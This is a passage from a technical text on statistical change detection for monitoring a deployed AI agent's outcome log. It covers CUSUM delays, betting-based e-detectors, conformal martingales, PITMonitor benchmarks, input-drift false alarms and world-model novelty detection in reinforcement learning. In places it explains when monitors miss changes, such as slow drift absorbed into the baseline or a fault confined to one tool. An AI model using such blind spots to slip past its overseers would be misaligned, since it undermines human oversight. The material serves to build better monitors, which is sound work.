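Both results assume that observations are independent, that they follow one known distribution before the change and another known distribution after it, and that the change is abrupt and permanent. An outcome log meets these conditions only roughly. Bartroff and Tartakovsky note that Tze Leung Lai later extended the lower bound on the delay to dependent observations, provided that the average evidence per observation settles to a constant.

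Some statisticians consider Lorden's worst case too pessimistic, but Moustakides (2008) argues in *Sequential change detection revisited* that the gentler criteria assume the timing of a change doesn't depend on the data seen so far. This assumption is often false for an agent, because an operator who sees a run of failures may install a hasty fix that makes things worse, and an attacker may wait for a quiet spell before acting. Moustakides adds that simulations which place the change at an arbitrary time favour detectors built on the gentler criteria.

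### The price of fewer false alarms

For a delay in actual numbers, the limiting formula is too crude. Moustakides gives better ones, which treat the CUSUM total as a continuous random path, known as Brownian motion:

mean time to false alarm = (e^h − h − 1) / I

detection delay = (h − 1 + e^−h) / I

The table applies them to the fall from 90% to 80% success, where I is 0.044. The delays assume that the total starts at zero, which is the worst case.

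| Mean time to false alarm | Threshold h | Delay (predictions) | Failures before the alarm | Usual failures in that time | Delay by ln γ / I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.9 | 66 | 13 | 7 | 156 |
| 5,000 | 5.4 | 100 | 20 | 10 | 192 |
| 100,000 | 8.4 | 167 | 33 | 17 | 259 |

If the detector is set to give one false alarm per 1,000 predictions, it alerts the operator after about 13 failures, in a period when seven would have been normal. Making false alarms a hundred times rarer makes the delay only two and a half times as long, because each tenfold reduction adds about 50 predictions. For the shop agent, which makes 50 predictions a day, a detector set to give one false alarm every 100 days would take two days to detect the change.

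The limiting formula overestimates the delay here by about 93 predictions, mostly because the threshold is much higher than it needs to be. Setting h to ln 1,000 = 6.9 guarantees at least 1,000 predictions between false alarms, but the true figure is about 22,000 according to the better formula. An error of about 93 predictions hardly matters when the delay is thousands of predictions long.

The Brownian formulas are also approximate, because the real total moves in jumps. The jumps carry it past the threshold and prevent an operator from hitting a target false alarm rate exactly. The error is modest in this example. An exact calculation for a slightly rounded version, in which one failure offsets exactly six successes, gives a delay of about 63 predictions at one false alarm per 1,000 predictions.

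The size of the change affects the delay much more than the choice of threshold does. At the same false alarm rate, a detector designed for a fall from 90% to 50% needs about 10 predictions, and one designed for a fall to 87% needs about 250. A single run can be misleading when the change is small. Xie and colleagues show a run in which CUSUM, with a threshold of 2, detected a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation after 60 observations. The formulas above give an average delay of about 227, so that run was lucky. With a threshold of 1, the same run would have produced a false alarm 388 observations before the change.

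A CUSUM detector with a mean time to false alarm of 1,000 predictions still has about a 10% chance of a false alarm within the first 100, because the waiting time roughly follows an exponential distribution. Other detectors can be worse. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, point out that a detector can have a long average time to false alarm and still often raise an alarm early. A detector that alarms immediately on a tenth of all logs and after 1,111 predictions on the rest also averages 1,000. The hospital program instead limits the chance of a false alarm over a stated period. Its example allows a 5% chance in a year with one patient a day, which corresponds to a mean time to false alarm of roughly 7,100 patients.

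Operators can shorten the delay if they know when changes are possible. Moustakides analysed a version of CUSUM for changes that can occur only at observable moments, such as earthquakes that might damage a building. For an AI agent, software updates are a natural equivalent. Suppose updates arrive at random, about once per 1,000 predictions, and nothing else can alter the agent's success rate. At one false alarm per 100,000 predictions, the delay is then a little over 100 predictions by Moustakides's formulas, down from 167. The gain is negligible if possible change points are frequent, and the assumption fails if a change comes without a recorded update.

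### Why step-level predictions give earlier warning

These delays are measured in predictions, but operators care about the delay in tasks. If an agent logs one prediction per task, a delay of 66 predictions is 66 tasks. If it logs ten independent predictions per task, and the accuracy of all ten falls from 90% to 80%, each task supplies ten times as much evidence and the delay drops to under seven tasks. Logging several predictions per task is the main reason to expect an early warning from an outcome log.

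The gain is tenfold if the operator tolerates one false alarm per 1,000 predictions, which is now one per 100 tasks. Keeping the false-alarm rate at one per 1,000 tasks requires a threshold of 6.1, and the delay becomes 115 predictions, or 11.5 tasks. The gain is then nearly sixfold, and it approaches tenfold as the tolerated false-alarm rate falls.

Correlated predictions help less than independent ones. By a common rule of thumb, ten predictions with a correlation of 0.2 between each pair count as about 3.6 independent ones. If all ten share a single outcome, as in Hathidara's household experiment, they count as only one. A detector that treated those ten as independent would add 6.9 to its total after a single failed task, which exceeds the alarm threshold of 6.1. Since a tenth of tasks fail in normal operation, it would raise a false alarm about once every ten tasks.

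Xie and colleagues describe a version of CUSUM for dependent data that uses the probability of each outcome given everything observed before it. An agent can approximate this by forecasting each step just before taking it, using the results of earlier steps. After a failed login, for example, it should expect the next query to fail too, so that second failure should add little to the total.

The gain also depends on the steps shifting together. If an update affects only one of ten tools, the overall failure rate rises from 10% to 11%, well below the 14.5% at which the pooled total begins to climb. Running a separate detector for each tool would find the faulty one, but each detector's mean time to false alarm would have to be ten times as long to keep the overall false alarm rate the same. With one call per tool in each task, detection would take about 115 tasks.

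Waiting for outcomes adds to the delay. An agent's forecast that a customer will reply within a day cannot count as a failure until the day is over. In hospital data, *CGR-CUSUM* (2022) found that CUSUM on yes-or-no outcomes raised alarms about a year later than charts that followed patients continuously.

### Unknown changes and gradual drift

An operator seldom knows in advance how bad a change will be. If the detector is set for a fall to 80% but the success rate falls only to 87%, the failure rate of 13% is still below 14.5%, so the total tends to go down and the alarm comes only when failures happen to cluster. *Robust Score-Based Quickest Change Detection* (2024) illustrates how long the delay becomes in such cases. It also shows the opposite error, in which the total tends to rise before any change and only a very large threshold can prevent false alarms. This could easily happen after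 a short reference period. An agent that fails 15% of the time has about a one in ten chance of showing ten or fewer failures in its first 100 predictions. An operator who took 10% as its normal failure rate would then see the total rise slowly even though nothing was wrong.

When the new success rate is unknown, a detector can use the generalised likelihood ratio, which tries every possible new rate and change point and uses the combination that fits the data best. Lorden showed that this achieves the same limiting delay, ln γ / I, for a broad family of distributions. The detector has to keep old data and redo the search as each observation arrives, so practical versions search only a recent window. Another option is to take a weighted average over the possible new success rates.

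A detector that doesn't know the new distribution still takes longer to raise an alarm, because it has to learn that distribution from the first observations after the change. *Adaptive Sequential Change Detection using Mixtures of Predictive Distributions* (2026) shows that the extra delay depends on the divergence between the true new distribution and the estimated one. Its detector, PM-CuSum, keeps this delay lower than any single fixed window could. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas reach the limiting rate without knowing the distribution before or after the change. Their guarantee applies to independent observations and to changes that come after a long normal period, which gives the detector time to learn the original distribution.

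Gradual drift is harder to detect because the evidence starts out weak. If the success rate falls evenly from 90% to 80% over 200 predictions, the failure rate passes 14.5% only after about 90 of them, and until then the CUSUM total doesn't tend to rise. A detector can take the expected path of the decline into account, but *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations* (2021) shows that it then can't use CUSUM's simple updating rule and has to use a limited window of observations instead. If the operator keeps refreshing the reference period, a slow enough decline also becomes part of the detector's baseline.

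### Other classical detectors

The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure uses the same evidence as CUSUM but adds up the likelihood ratios for all possible change points, while CUSUM keeps only the largest. To update it, the operator adds 1 to the previous value and multiplies by 2 after a failure or by 0.889 after a success. Its limiting delay is the same as CUSUM's. *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (2009) compared the two and, according to Bartroff and Tartakovsky, found that CUSUM is quicker if the change comes soon after monitoring begins and Shiryaev–Roberts is quicker if it comes late. An agent that has run normally for months is closer to the second case. For both procedures, however, the operator must know the success rates before and after the change, which Volkhonskiy, Burnaev and colleagues (2017), in *Inductive Conformal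 Martingales for Change-Point Detection*, regard as the main weakness of all the classical methods.

*Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (2007) estimates how long ago the last change happened. After each observation, the method assigns a probability to every possible run length, which is the number of observations since the last change. Each run either grows by one or drops back to zero, and runs that predicted the latest outcome well gain probability. This helps the operator find when an agent's behaviour changed, and the method can handle repeated changes. The operator has to supply a prior estimate of how often changes occur and a rule for turning the probabilities into an alarm. A rule such as "alarm if a change in the last 50 lines is 90% likely" doesn't set the mean time to false alarm, so the operator would have to find it by simulation.

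*Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* (Bifet and Gavaldà, 2007) presents ADWIN, a method that sets the window length automatically. The window grows while the data look stable. ADWIN repeatedly splits it into an older and a newer part, and drops the older part if the two averages differ by more than chance would explain. The user does not have to guess how fast changes will come, and the method has proven limits on its rates of false positives and false negatives. ADWIN detects falls as well as rises, so on an outcome log it could also catch surprise that has become suspiciously low. It requires values within a fixed range, so the surprisal must be capped first. Because its guarantees do not rely on a model of the change, it needs a larger gap to raise an alarm than a CUSUM tuned to the right shift.

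## Alarms that stay valid under constant checking, and their tests on simulated data

Instead of CUSUM, an operator might run an ordinary significance test on each day's log entries and investigate whenever the p-value falls below 5%. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if nothing has changed. If nothing has changed, each day has a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of two weeks without a false alarm is 0.95^14, or 49%, and the chance of a year without one is about one in 135 million. The operator would average about 18 false alarms a year.

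False alarms build up more slowly if the operator tests all the data since deployment at each check, because successive tests then share most of their data. The chance of at least one false alarm is about 19% after ten checks and 37% after a hundred, and it keeps rising towards 100%.

Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, measured false alarms from repeated testing of language-model judges, which grade the output of other AI systems. A common way to monitor a judge is to compare its scores with human scores over a rolling window and apply a 5% test after every new score. In Li's experiment, this method raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams in which nothing changed. On streams that did contain a change, 16 of the 60 alarms came before the change.

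The Bonferroni correction solves the problem for a fixed period by dividing the 5% by the planned number of checks. For a year of daily checks, the threshold becomes a p-value of 0.014%. But the operator has to choose the number of checks in advance, and when the year ends, none of the 5% is left for further checks.

### Betting against "nothing has changed"

The alternative is to treat monitoring as gambling. A gambler starts with one unit of money and, at each log line, bets that something has changed, at odds that are fair if nothing has. If nothing has changed, she can't expect to profit, whatever her strategy. If she gets rich anyway, something has probably changed.

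Suppose 90% of an agent's tool calls normally succeed and the gambler suspects that the rate has fallen to 80%. A failure multiplies her money by 0.20/0.10 = 2, and a success multiplies it by 0.80/0.90 = 0.889. At the normal success rate the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.889 = 1, so the bet is fair. At 80% it is 1.11. The twelve log lines from the CUSUM example would give her this run:

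| Lines | Outcomes | Money afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | failure | 2.00 |
| 2–8 | seven successes | 0.88 |
| 9–10 | two failures | 3.51 |
| 11 | success | 3.12 |
| 12 | failure | 6.24 |

Statisticians call the multiplier from a single bet an e-value. The running total is an e-process, meaning that if nothing has changed, its average is at most 1 whenever the gambler decides to stop. Ville's inequality, published in 1939, then limits the probability that her money ever reaches 20 units to at most 1/20. If she stopped on reaching 20 and had more than a 5% chance of getting there, her average final wealth would exceed 1, which fair bets don't allow. An operator who sounds the alarm at 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, even if she checks after every line for ten years. In the run above, two more failures would bring the total to 24.9 and trigger the alarm.

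The logarithm of the gambler's money is the CUSUM total without the floor at zero.

Forecasts in an outcome log vary, and a convenient bet for that case multiplies the gambler's money by 1 plus half the excess surprise of each line. If the forecasts are calibrated given everything known when the agent made them, excess surprise averages zero and the bet is fair. For a forecast of 0.90, the multipliers are 1.99 after a failure and 0.89 after a success, almost the same as before. For a forecast of 0.60, they are 1.12 and 0.92, so the gambler risks less on lines that carry less evidence. No published experiment seems to have tried this bet on an agent's log.

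The bet would raise false alarms on many current agents, because it treats calibration as the normal state. Kaddour and colleagues found that one coding agent gave itself a 73% chance of success on average but succeeded 35% of the time. If an agent stated 73% for every repair and succeeded at that rate, the gambler's money would typically pass 20 after about 20 repairs, without any drift. The operator has to bet against the agent's usual level of excess surprise instead, or use a method that tests whether calibration has changed.

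### Never a false alarm, or seldom one

A gambler who starts betting on the first day loses money while there is no drift. In the tool-call example, her money shrinks by about 3.6% per line in normal operation and is down to about 10^−16 after 1,000 lines. If the success rate then falls to 80%, she needs roughly 890 more lines to reach 20.

She can avoid most of this loss by dividing her first unit among many possible starting times. Half of it starts at line 1, a sixth at line 2, a twelfth at line 3, and a share of 1/(s(s + 1)) at each line s. These shares add up to 1, so Ville's inequality still applies. She holds each share in cash until its starting line. The share that starts at line 1,001 is only about a millionth of a unit and has to grow twenty-millionfold, but money grows exponentially after a change, so this takes about 380 lines instead of 890. After 10,000 quiet lines, it takes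 about 480 lines instead of 8,300.

Even so, a lifetime limit on false alarms slows detection. CUSUM, with a mean time to false alarm of 5,000 lines, needed about 100 lines to detect the same fall, and its delay did not depend on how long the agent had run normally. In *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026) prove that if the probability of ever raising a false alarm must stay below a fixed level, any detector's delay must grow at least logarithmically with the time before the change, even if the detector knows the exact distribution of the data before and after it.

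A detector also cannot offer both kinds of guarantee, as Bhattacharyya and Ramdas point out. If its mean time to false alarm is finite, it will raise a false alarm if it runs long enough. If it has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, it never alarms on at least 95% of unchanged streams, so its mean time to false alarm is infinite.

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, adapted the betting method to the mean time to false alarm. The gambler receives a new unit of money at every line and starts a new series of bets with it. If nothing has changed, her average total when she stops is at most the average number of lines so far. So if she stops when her total reaches 5,000, a false alarm takes at least 5,000 lines on average. With the likelihood ratios of the tool-call example, this is the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, but the proof works for any fair bets and doesn't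 require independent observations or a known distribution. According to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), a survey of betting methods, e-detectors are the first procedures with a proven mean time to false alarm for many such problems.

Shin and colleagues demonstrated the method on the points difference in each game of the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team. They assumed only that no difference exceeded 80 points and that the team's average was at most −1 before the change. They set the mean time to false alarm to at least 1,000 games, which is more than ten seasons. The detector raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had rejoined the team. The same method would suit excess surprise, because it is also bounded once the operator caps the stated probabilities. With a cap of 99%, excess surprise lies between −0.28 and 4.55 nats.

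An operator who investigates each alarm and then restarts the detector can tolerate an occasional false alarm, and should prefer the shorter delay. A lifetime limit makes more sense if an alarm shuts the agent down automatically. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas offer a middle option. Their detectors with a mean time to false alarm of γ also have at most an m/γ chance of a false alarm within the first m observations. For the shop agent, with 50 predictions a day and γ = 5,000, the chance of a false alarm in the first week is at most 7%.

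### What the gambler can bet on

Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, bet on the probability integral transform (PIT), which is the probability the forecast gave to values at or below the one that occurred. If a weather forecast gave a 30% chance to temperatures at or below the one observed, the PIT is 0.30. For yes-or-no events, the PIT is drawn at random from a range that depends on the forecast and the outcome. If the forecast chance of success was 0.90, a failure gives a random number between 0 and 0.10, and a success gives one between 0.10 and 1.

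If the forecasts are calibrated, every PIT value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. If the true success rate falls to 80%, twice as many values as expected land in the lowest tenth. The gambler fits a curve to the earlier values and uses its height at the new value as her multiplier. She makes money if the values keep clustering in any part of the range, so the test can detect biased, overconfident and underconfident forecasts.

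*Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (Grob, Daniele and Ziegel, 2026) applied this method to inflation forecasts for the United States, the euro area and Switzerland. Miscalibration was concentrated in distinct episodes. One family of models was generally overconfident. Its worst failures came during the financial crisis for US inflation and, for the euro area, when prices surged after the pandemic. Tests on the whole period often missed such episodes, because forecasts that are too low in one spell can cancel out forecasts that are too high in another. The forecasts came from statistical models rather than AI agents, but like the entries in an agent's outcome log, they were probabilistic and their outcomes later became known.

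Late outcomes weaken the test. If each outcome arrives after 50 further forecasts, successive bets overlap and the simple product is no longer a valid e-process. Arnold and colleagues divide the data into 50 interleaved series, bet on each separately and average the results. The threshold also has to rise, from 20 to about 213 in this case, to keep the lifetime guarantee. Each series contains only a fiftieth of the data, so evidence would build up very slowly in a log of customer replies that take a day to arrive. Tool calls that return before the next forecast need no correction.

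Conformal test martingales work with any score of how strange an observation is, such as the surprisal or excess surprise of a log line, and don't require calibrated forecasts. They rank each new score among all earlier ones. If the order of the observations carries no information, a condition called exchangeability, every rank is equally likely. The gambler bets that high or low ranks will become more common. In one simple version, a score in the top 5% multiplies her money by up to 1.5, and a score in the bottom 5% by as little as 0.5. An agent that has always been overconfident raises no alarm, because its new scores are compared with earlier ones that were just as high. But any change in the scores can raise one, even if it comes from a harmless change in the mix of tasks.

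These martingales have two weaknesses. First, the new scores after a change join the comparison group and soon look ordinary. According to *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026), this contamination is worst when the change comes early, because the new scores quickly make up a large part of the group. Second, the gambler loses money during quiet periods. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that this can make the detection delay grow in proportion to the time before the change, and they prevent it by starting new bets at every observation. In a simulation with a shift of 1.2 standard deviations, their version detected the latest changes up to about 350 times faster than the original. It can detect any change in the distribution, but the proofs assume independent observations.

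*Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* and Liu and colleagues avoid contamination by comparing every new score with a fixed reference period. But a finite reference period is never perfectly typical, so a gambler could profit from its quirks even without drift. To prevent this, Liu and colleagues deduct from every bet an amount equal to the possible error in the reference data. They also start a new set of bets at every observation, and the user tunes only the two error levels.

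The first test used a shift of one standard deviation and 1,000 reference values. An earlier detector with a fixed reference had a median delay of 24 observations when the shift came immediately and 216 when it came after 4,000 normal observations. For the later shift, the new detector found 90% of cases within 72 observations, while the earlier one needed 245 to find the same share. In a test on photographs that became corrupted after 8,000 clean ones, the median delay was 51 for the new detector and 245 for the earlier one. The score in that test was an image classifier's uncertainty, so the detectors had no information about whether the classifier was right.

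The tax also prevents the detector from catching small changes. With 95% confidence and 1,000 reference values, the average rank has to move by more than 0.043 on a scale from 0 to 1 before any bet becomes profitable. If a tool's success rate falls from 90% to 80% and all forecasts are equal, the average rank of its surprisal moves by 0.05, which is just above that threshold. With 100 reference values, the threshold is 0.136, so the detector might never detect the drop.

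### Ignoring harmless changes in the tasks

In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) try to separate a change in the inputs from a change in how inputs relate to outcomes. Their example is a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If more young adults arrive at the hospital, an ordinary conformal martingale may raise an alarm even though the predictions are no worse. It should raise an alarm if a new microbe appears that is especially dangerous to children, because that changes how inputs relate to outcomes.

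WATCH runs two martingales. The first monitors only the inputs. When it detects a shift, the second starts to give more weight to past cases that resemble the new ones, so that a familiar kind of patient doesn't register as unusual just because it has become more common. If the second martingale still raises an alarm, either the inputs have shifted too far for reweighting to correct or their relation to the outcomes has changed. An alarm from the second alone suggests that the relation has changed. For an outcome log, this could help distinguish harder tasks from a broken tool.

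In a test on medical spending data, the mix of cases shifted after 500 of 3,000 observations without harming the predictions. The ordinary martingale raised an alarm, but WATCH did not. WATCH took an average of 116, 190 and 173 observations to detect harmful changes in three datasets, while a method that directly tracked how often outcomes fell outside the predicted range took 537, 603 and 803. Most of that advantage disappeared when the researchers controlled the mean time to false alarm instead of the lifetime probability of one. The delays were then 102, 156 and 143 observations for WATCH and 111, 154 and 193 for the other method.

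The guarantee depends on estimating the shift in inputs correctly. It also requires that, once the values of past observations are known, their order doesn't help predict the next one. Early versions of the paper left out this condition, and a later version added it along with a counterexample to the original theorem. An agent's log could easily violate the condition, since a query is more likely to fail just after a failed login than an hour later.

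### PITMonitor on 10,000 simulated streams

*When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) combines PIT values, ranks and staggered starting times in a detector called PITMonitor. It tests for changes in calibration rather than poor calibration itself, so it would not flag an agent that had always been overconfident to the same degree.

For each prediction, PITMonitor computes the PIT and ranks it among all the PITs so far. It converts the rank to a number between 0 and 1 and sorts it into one of 100 bins. The multiplier is 100 times the share of earlier numbers in that bin, counting one artificial entry per bin at the start. If a bin holds 15 of 1,000 entries, for instance, the multiplier is 1.5. The detector then updates its total:

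new total = multiplier × (old total + the share that starts now)

The shares are the sequence described earlier (1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on), and the alarm sounds at 20. This one line of arithmetic replaces a separate calculation for every possible change point. After an alarm, a second calculation estimates when the change happened.

Farran tested PITMonitor on 10,000 streams from FriedmanDrift, which generates artificial numerical prediction problems. Each stream had 2,500 samples before a change in the data and 2,500 after it. A neural network trained on 10,000 examples predicted each value as a normal distribution, and it was accurate and well calibrated before the change. Farran also tested all seven detectors in River, a widely used software library, with their default settings. For each detector, the table gives the share of streams with a false alarm and, for each type of change, the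 share on which it detected the change and the average delay in samples.

| Detector | False alarms | Abrupt change | Gradual change | Local, expanding change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PITMonitor | 3.8% | 96.2%, 77 | 96.2%, 189 | 96.2%, 1,919 |
| ADWIN | 0.9% | 99.1%, 27 | 99.1%, 27 | 99.1%, 115 |
| HDDM_A | 6.0% | 94.0%, 60 | 94.0%, 168 | 52.5%, 2,032 |
| DDM | 9.2% | 90.8%, 405 | 90.0%, 666 | 22.0%, 2,050 |
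| HDDM_W | 90.5% | 9.4%, 15 | 9.4%, 46 | 9.4%, 586 |
| EDDM | 91.3% | 8.7%, 344 | 8.7%, 562 | 1.6%, 1,759 |
| KSWIN | 97.1% | 2.9%, 16 | 2.8%, 172 | 2.8%, 656 |
| Page–Hinkley | 99.6% | 0.4%, 1 | 0.4%, 6 | 0.4%, 70 |

Every detector stopped at its first alarm, so one that raised a false alarm could not go on to find the change. PITMonitor and ADWIN each found the change on every stream where they had not already raised a false alarm. ADWIN was faster on all three types of change and raised fewer false alarms.

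PITMonitor's advantage is that it limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% over the whole life of a stream, while ADWIN limits false alarms only within each window. If ADWIN's false alarms continued at 0.9% per 2,500 samples, about 30% of streams would have one within 100,000 samples. The shop agent would take more than five years to make 100,000 predictions, so an operator who expects to replace it sooner has little reason to accept PITMonitor's longer delay.

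The poor results in the lower half of the table reflect default settings more than the methods themselves. Page–Hinkley is closely related to CUSUM, and its false-alarm rate depends on the threshold. When Li tuned a Page–Hinkley detector on streams without drift, it stayed within its false-alarm limit but detected only 8% of the cases in which a judge had become more lenient. Four of the River detectors are designed for a series of right and wrong answers. Farran gave them numerical errors split at the median of the training data, so about half of all normal predictions counted as wrong.

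The gradual change also began abruptly. For 500 samples, the stream drew from the old and the new distribution with equal probability, so it switched suddenly to a half-and-half mixture. This may be why ADWIN needed 27 samples for both the sudden and the gradual change. The local change affected only some kinds of input at first and spread in three stages. PITMonitor typically raised the alarm only after more than three quarters of the stream following the start of the change had passed, so a fault confined to one of an agent's tools could go unnoticed for a long time.

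PITMonitor also raises an alarm if calibration improves. An update that made an overconfident agent more realistic would trigger it, and the operator would have to check the PIT values to see which way they had moved. The detector also weakens after a long stable period, because its bins are full of old entries and adapt slowly, while the new PITs gradually join the comparison group and stop looking unusual. If the evidence doesn't reach the threshold before the signal fades, PITMonitor may never raise an alarm. Farran's streams were stable for only 2,500 samples, or 50 days for the shop agent, so the experiment did not test this.

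A timely alarm can at least help identify its cause. The estimated change point was off by an average of 1.2 samples for the abrupt change and 6.8 for the gradual one, which would usually be close enough to match the change to a particular software update. For the local change, the average error was 1,839 samples.

### The "cry wolf" experiment

Many operators monitor a model's inputs because these are available immediately and outcomes often aren't. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, tested five detectors of input drift on census records with 14 features, such as age and occupation. On each of 30 simulated days, the detectors compared a new batch of records with the reference data. Both came from the same source, so every alarm was false.

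The worst results came from the population stability index, a measure from credit scoring. It divides a feature into bins, here ten. For each bin it multiplies the change in the bin's share of records by the logarithm of the ratio between the new and the old share, and it then adds up the results. By a common convention, a total above 0.2 means drift. These are the average numbers of days with a false alarm, out of 30:

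| Records per day | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 250 | 300 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days with a false alarm | 30.0 | 29.0 | 12.2 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0 |

The conventional limit does not depend on batch size. With ten equally full bins and 50 records, chance alone produces an average index of about 0.18 for each feature, just under the limit, and with 14 features at least one will nearly always exceed it. The shop agent resolves 50 predictions a day, so checking this index daily would raise an alarm almost every day.

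The other four detectors raised far fewer false alarms, on at most three days in 30 even with the smallest batches. One of them, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, compares the cumulative distributions of two samples. With 200 records a day, it detected a 20-year shift in age on 90% of the days and raised its first alarm after two days on average. Another, maximum mean discrepancy, never detected the shift.

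Singh reports that a Bonferroni correction substantially reduced false alarms, but the detailed results are identical with and without it. The uncorrected Kolmogorov–Smirnov test also raised an alarm on fewer than one day in 30, although testing each of 14 features at the 5% level should raise alarms far more often. The software may have applied a correction in both cases. The result for the population stability index doesn't depend on whether it did.

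None of the five detectors used forecasts or outcomes, so the experiment gives no direct evidence about surprise. But it shows how badly a fixed limit can perform when the operator hasn't worked out how much the measure varies by chance. A fixed limit on average daily surprisal would have the same problem.

### What simulated streams leave out

In nearly all these simulations, observations are independent and nothing changes until the moment chosen for the drift to start. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026) warn in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* that data collected over time often depend on earlier data, which breaks the assumption of exchangeability. An agent's log may break it too, for example if Mondays are busy and weekends are quiet. In the tool-call example, five failures caused by one failed login would also take the gambler past 20 immediately. Ville's inequality wouldn't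 apply, because the later bets weren't fair.

The simulated forecasters also stay the same after the change, whereas an agent may adapt its forecasts, which would shorten the rise in surprise. PITMonitor needs a lasting change in the PIT values, and Farran notes that it may miss brief ones. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* adds that an agent that keeps learning may have no stable baseline. It also lists sources of drift in a deployed system, including the model, the documents it retrieves, its tools and user feedback, but FriedmanDrift changes only the rule that links inputs to outcomes.

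Simulations record outcomes without error, but an agent's outcomes may come from a language-model judge that can itself change. Li therefore has the judge regularly re-score a fixed set of examples that humans have already graded. The agent's work can't affect those scores, so a shift in them must come from the judge. When Li replaced one version of the Gemini model with another as judge, the method identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs. This experiment is the closest of these to a deployed system because its scores came from real language models, although the monitor tracked grades and not an agent's forecasts.

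Li also simulated a drop in quality that affected only one topic. A single monitor for all topics never detected a mild drop at any of three sampling rates, but separate monitors for each topic did.

A delay counted in samples also doesn't measure how much damage an agent does before the alarm. PITMonitor took 77 samples to detect the abrupt change, and each of those samples was a less accurate numerical prediction. For an agent, 77 log lines could record a few search calls that it retried successfully, or 77 refunds to the wrong customers.

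## Experiments on game-playing and robotic agents in changed environments

Experiments with reinforcement learning agents can test whether an alarm comes before failures, which simulated data streams can't do because they have no task to fail at. These agents learn by trial and error to collect reward, a number they receive after each step, for example for the distance they have just run. Researchers train an agent until it performs well, then freeze it so that it stops learning. After a period of normal operation, they change the environment at a known moment, perhaps by increasing gravity or weakening a joint, and check whether an alarm based on prediction error sounds before the reward falls.

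The predictions usually come from a world model, which learns to predict the next observation from the current one and the chosen action. Few of these studies calculate surprisal, but prediction error is closely related to it. If a model predicts a sensor reading with normally distributed errors of fixed variance, the surprisal is a constant plus the squared error divided by twice the variance. A reading three standard deviations from the prediction then has 4.5 nats more surprisal than one that matches it exactly.

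### How much falling reward can reveal

A plain average of the reward is a weak baseline to compare with prediction error. *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg and Mannor, 2021) presents a better alarm based on reward. Greenberg and Mannor recorded thousands of episodes (complete runs of a task) from frozen agents. One agent controlled HalfCheetah, a simulated two-dimensional robot that earns reward for running fast. Its rewards were correlated over hundreds of steps, and some parts of an episode were much noisier than others. Ordinary tests such as CUSUM assume independent observations, and a plain average gives the noisy parts as much weight as the steady ones.

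Greenberg and Mannor's test gives less weight to noisier rewards. Suppose an episode has two uncorrelated rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 10, and a fault lowers both by 1. Their sum falls by only 0.2 standard deviations. Dividing each reward by its variance before adding them makes the sum fall by 1.0 standard deviation. Greenberg and Mannor proved that this weighting is optimal if the rewards are normally distributed and fall by the same amount at every step.

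The researchers set the threshold by drawing whole episodes at random from the normal recordings, which preserved the correlations within each episode. They aimed for a 5% chance of a false alarm in 30 to 50 episodes, and the measured rates were close to 5%.

In Pendulum, where an agent must keep a pole upright, the plain average missed even a tripling of the penalty for using force, while the weighted tests caught it every time, usually within a few episodes. They also detected a shortened pole even though total reward had risen, because reward had fallen in the steady parts of the episode. A lengthened pole had the opposite effect, and the basic weighted test failed to detect it. Running several tests side by side under a common false-alarm limit was the most robust choice.

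### The KL bound

Early work on prediction error used change detection. *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (Danesh and Fern, 2021) compared models that forecast an agent's observations and scored them on detection delay and false alarms. Its most sophisticated model, RIQN, became a standard baseline for later methods. RIQN passes its prediction errors to CUSUM, and the user has to tune the threshold for each environment. Another baseline, PEDM, uses several neural networks to predict the next step. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) called PEDM the state of the art.

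In *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (2025, first posted in 2023), Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues wanted to avoid tuning a threshold, because choosing one in advance requires some idea of what the change will look like, which an operator may not have. They also rejected reward as a signal, because it may arrive rarely and by the time it falls it may be too late to recover.

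The method uses the world model of the DreamerV2 agent. At each step, the model estimates the state of the world from its history alone, then revises the estimate using the current screen image. Bayesian surprise is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two estimates. In the earlier example of the veteran agent, Bayesian surprise faded with experience. That is less of a problem here because the model is frozen and each estimate concerns the current situation, not a long-run success rate.

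The threshold comes from two further estimates, one made from the screen without any history and one made with neither. With all divergences measured from the full estimate, the model treats an observation as normal if

surprise ≤ divergence from the estimate with neither − divergence from the estimate with the screen only

The right-hand side measures how much the screen helps on its own. Suppose the two divergences on the right are normally 10 and 3 nats. The threshold is then 10 − 3 = 7 nats, so a surprise of 1 nat doesn't trigger the alarm. If the cars in a road-crossing game become invisible, surprise might jump to 9 nats, while the screen-only estimate gets worse and its divergence rises from 3 to 8. The threshold drops to 2 nats, and the alarm is triggered because surprise is now above it.

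Zollicoffer and colleagues tested the method on a grid world, four Atari games and four simulated robots, running 300 episodes in each changed environment. The table gives average delays in steps for some of the changes. "Image comparison" is their own simpler method, which compares the predicted screen with the model's reconstruction of the real one and needs a tuned threshold.

| Change | KL bound | Image comparison | RIQN |
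|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: cars become invisible | 0.01 or less | 2.3 | 2.9 |
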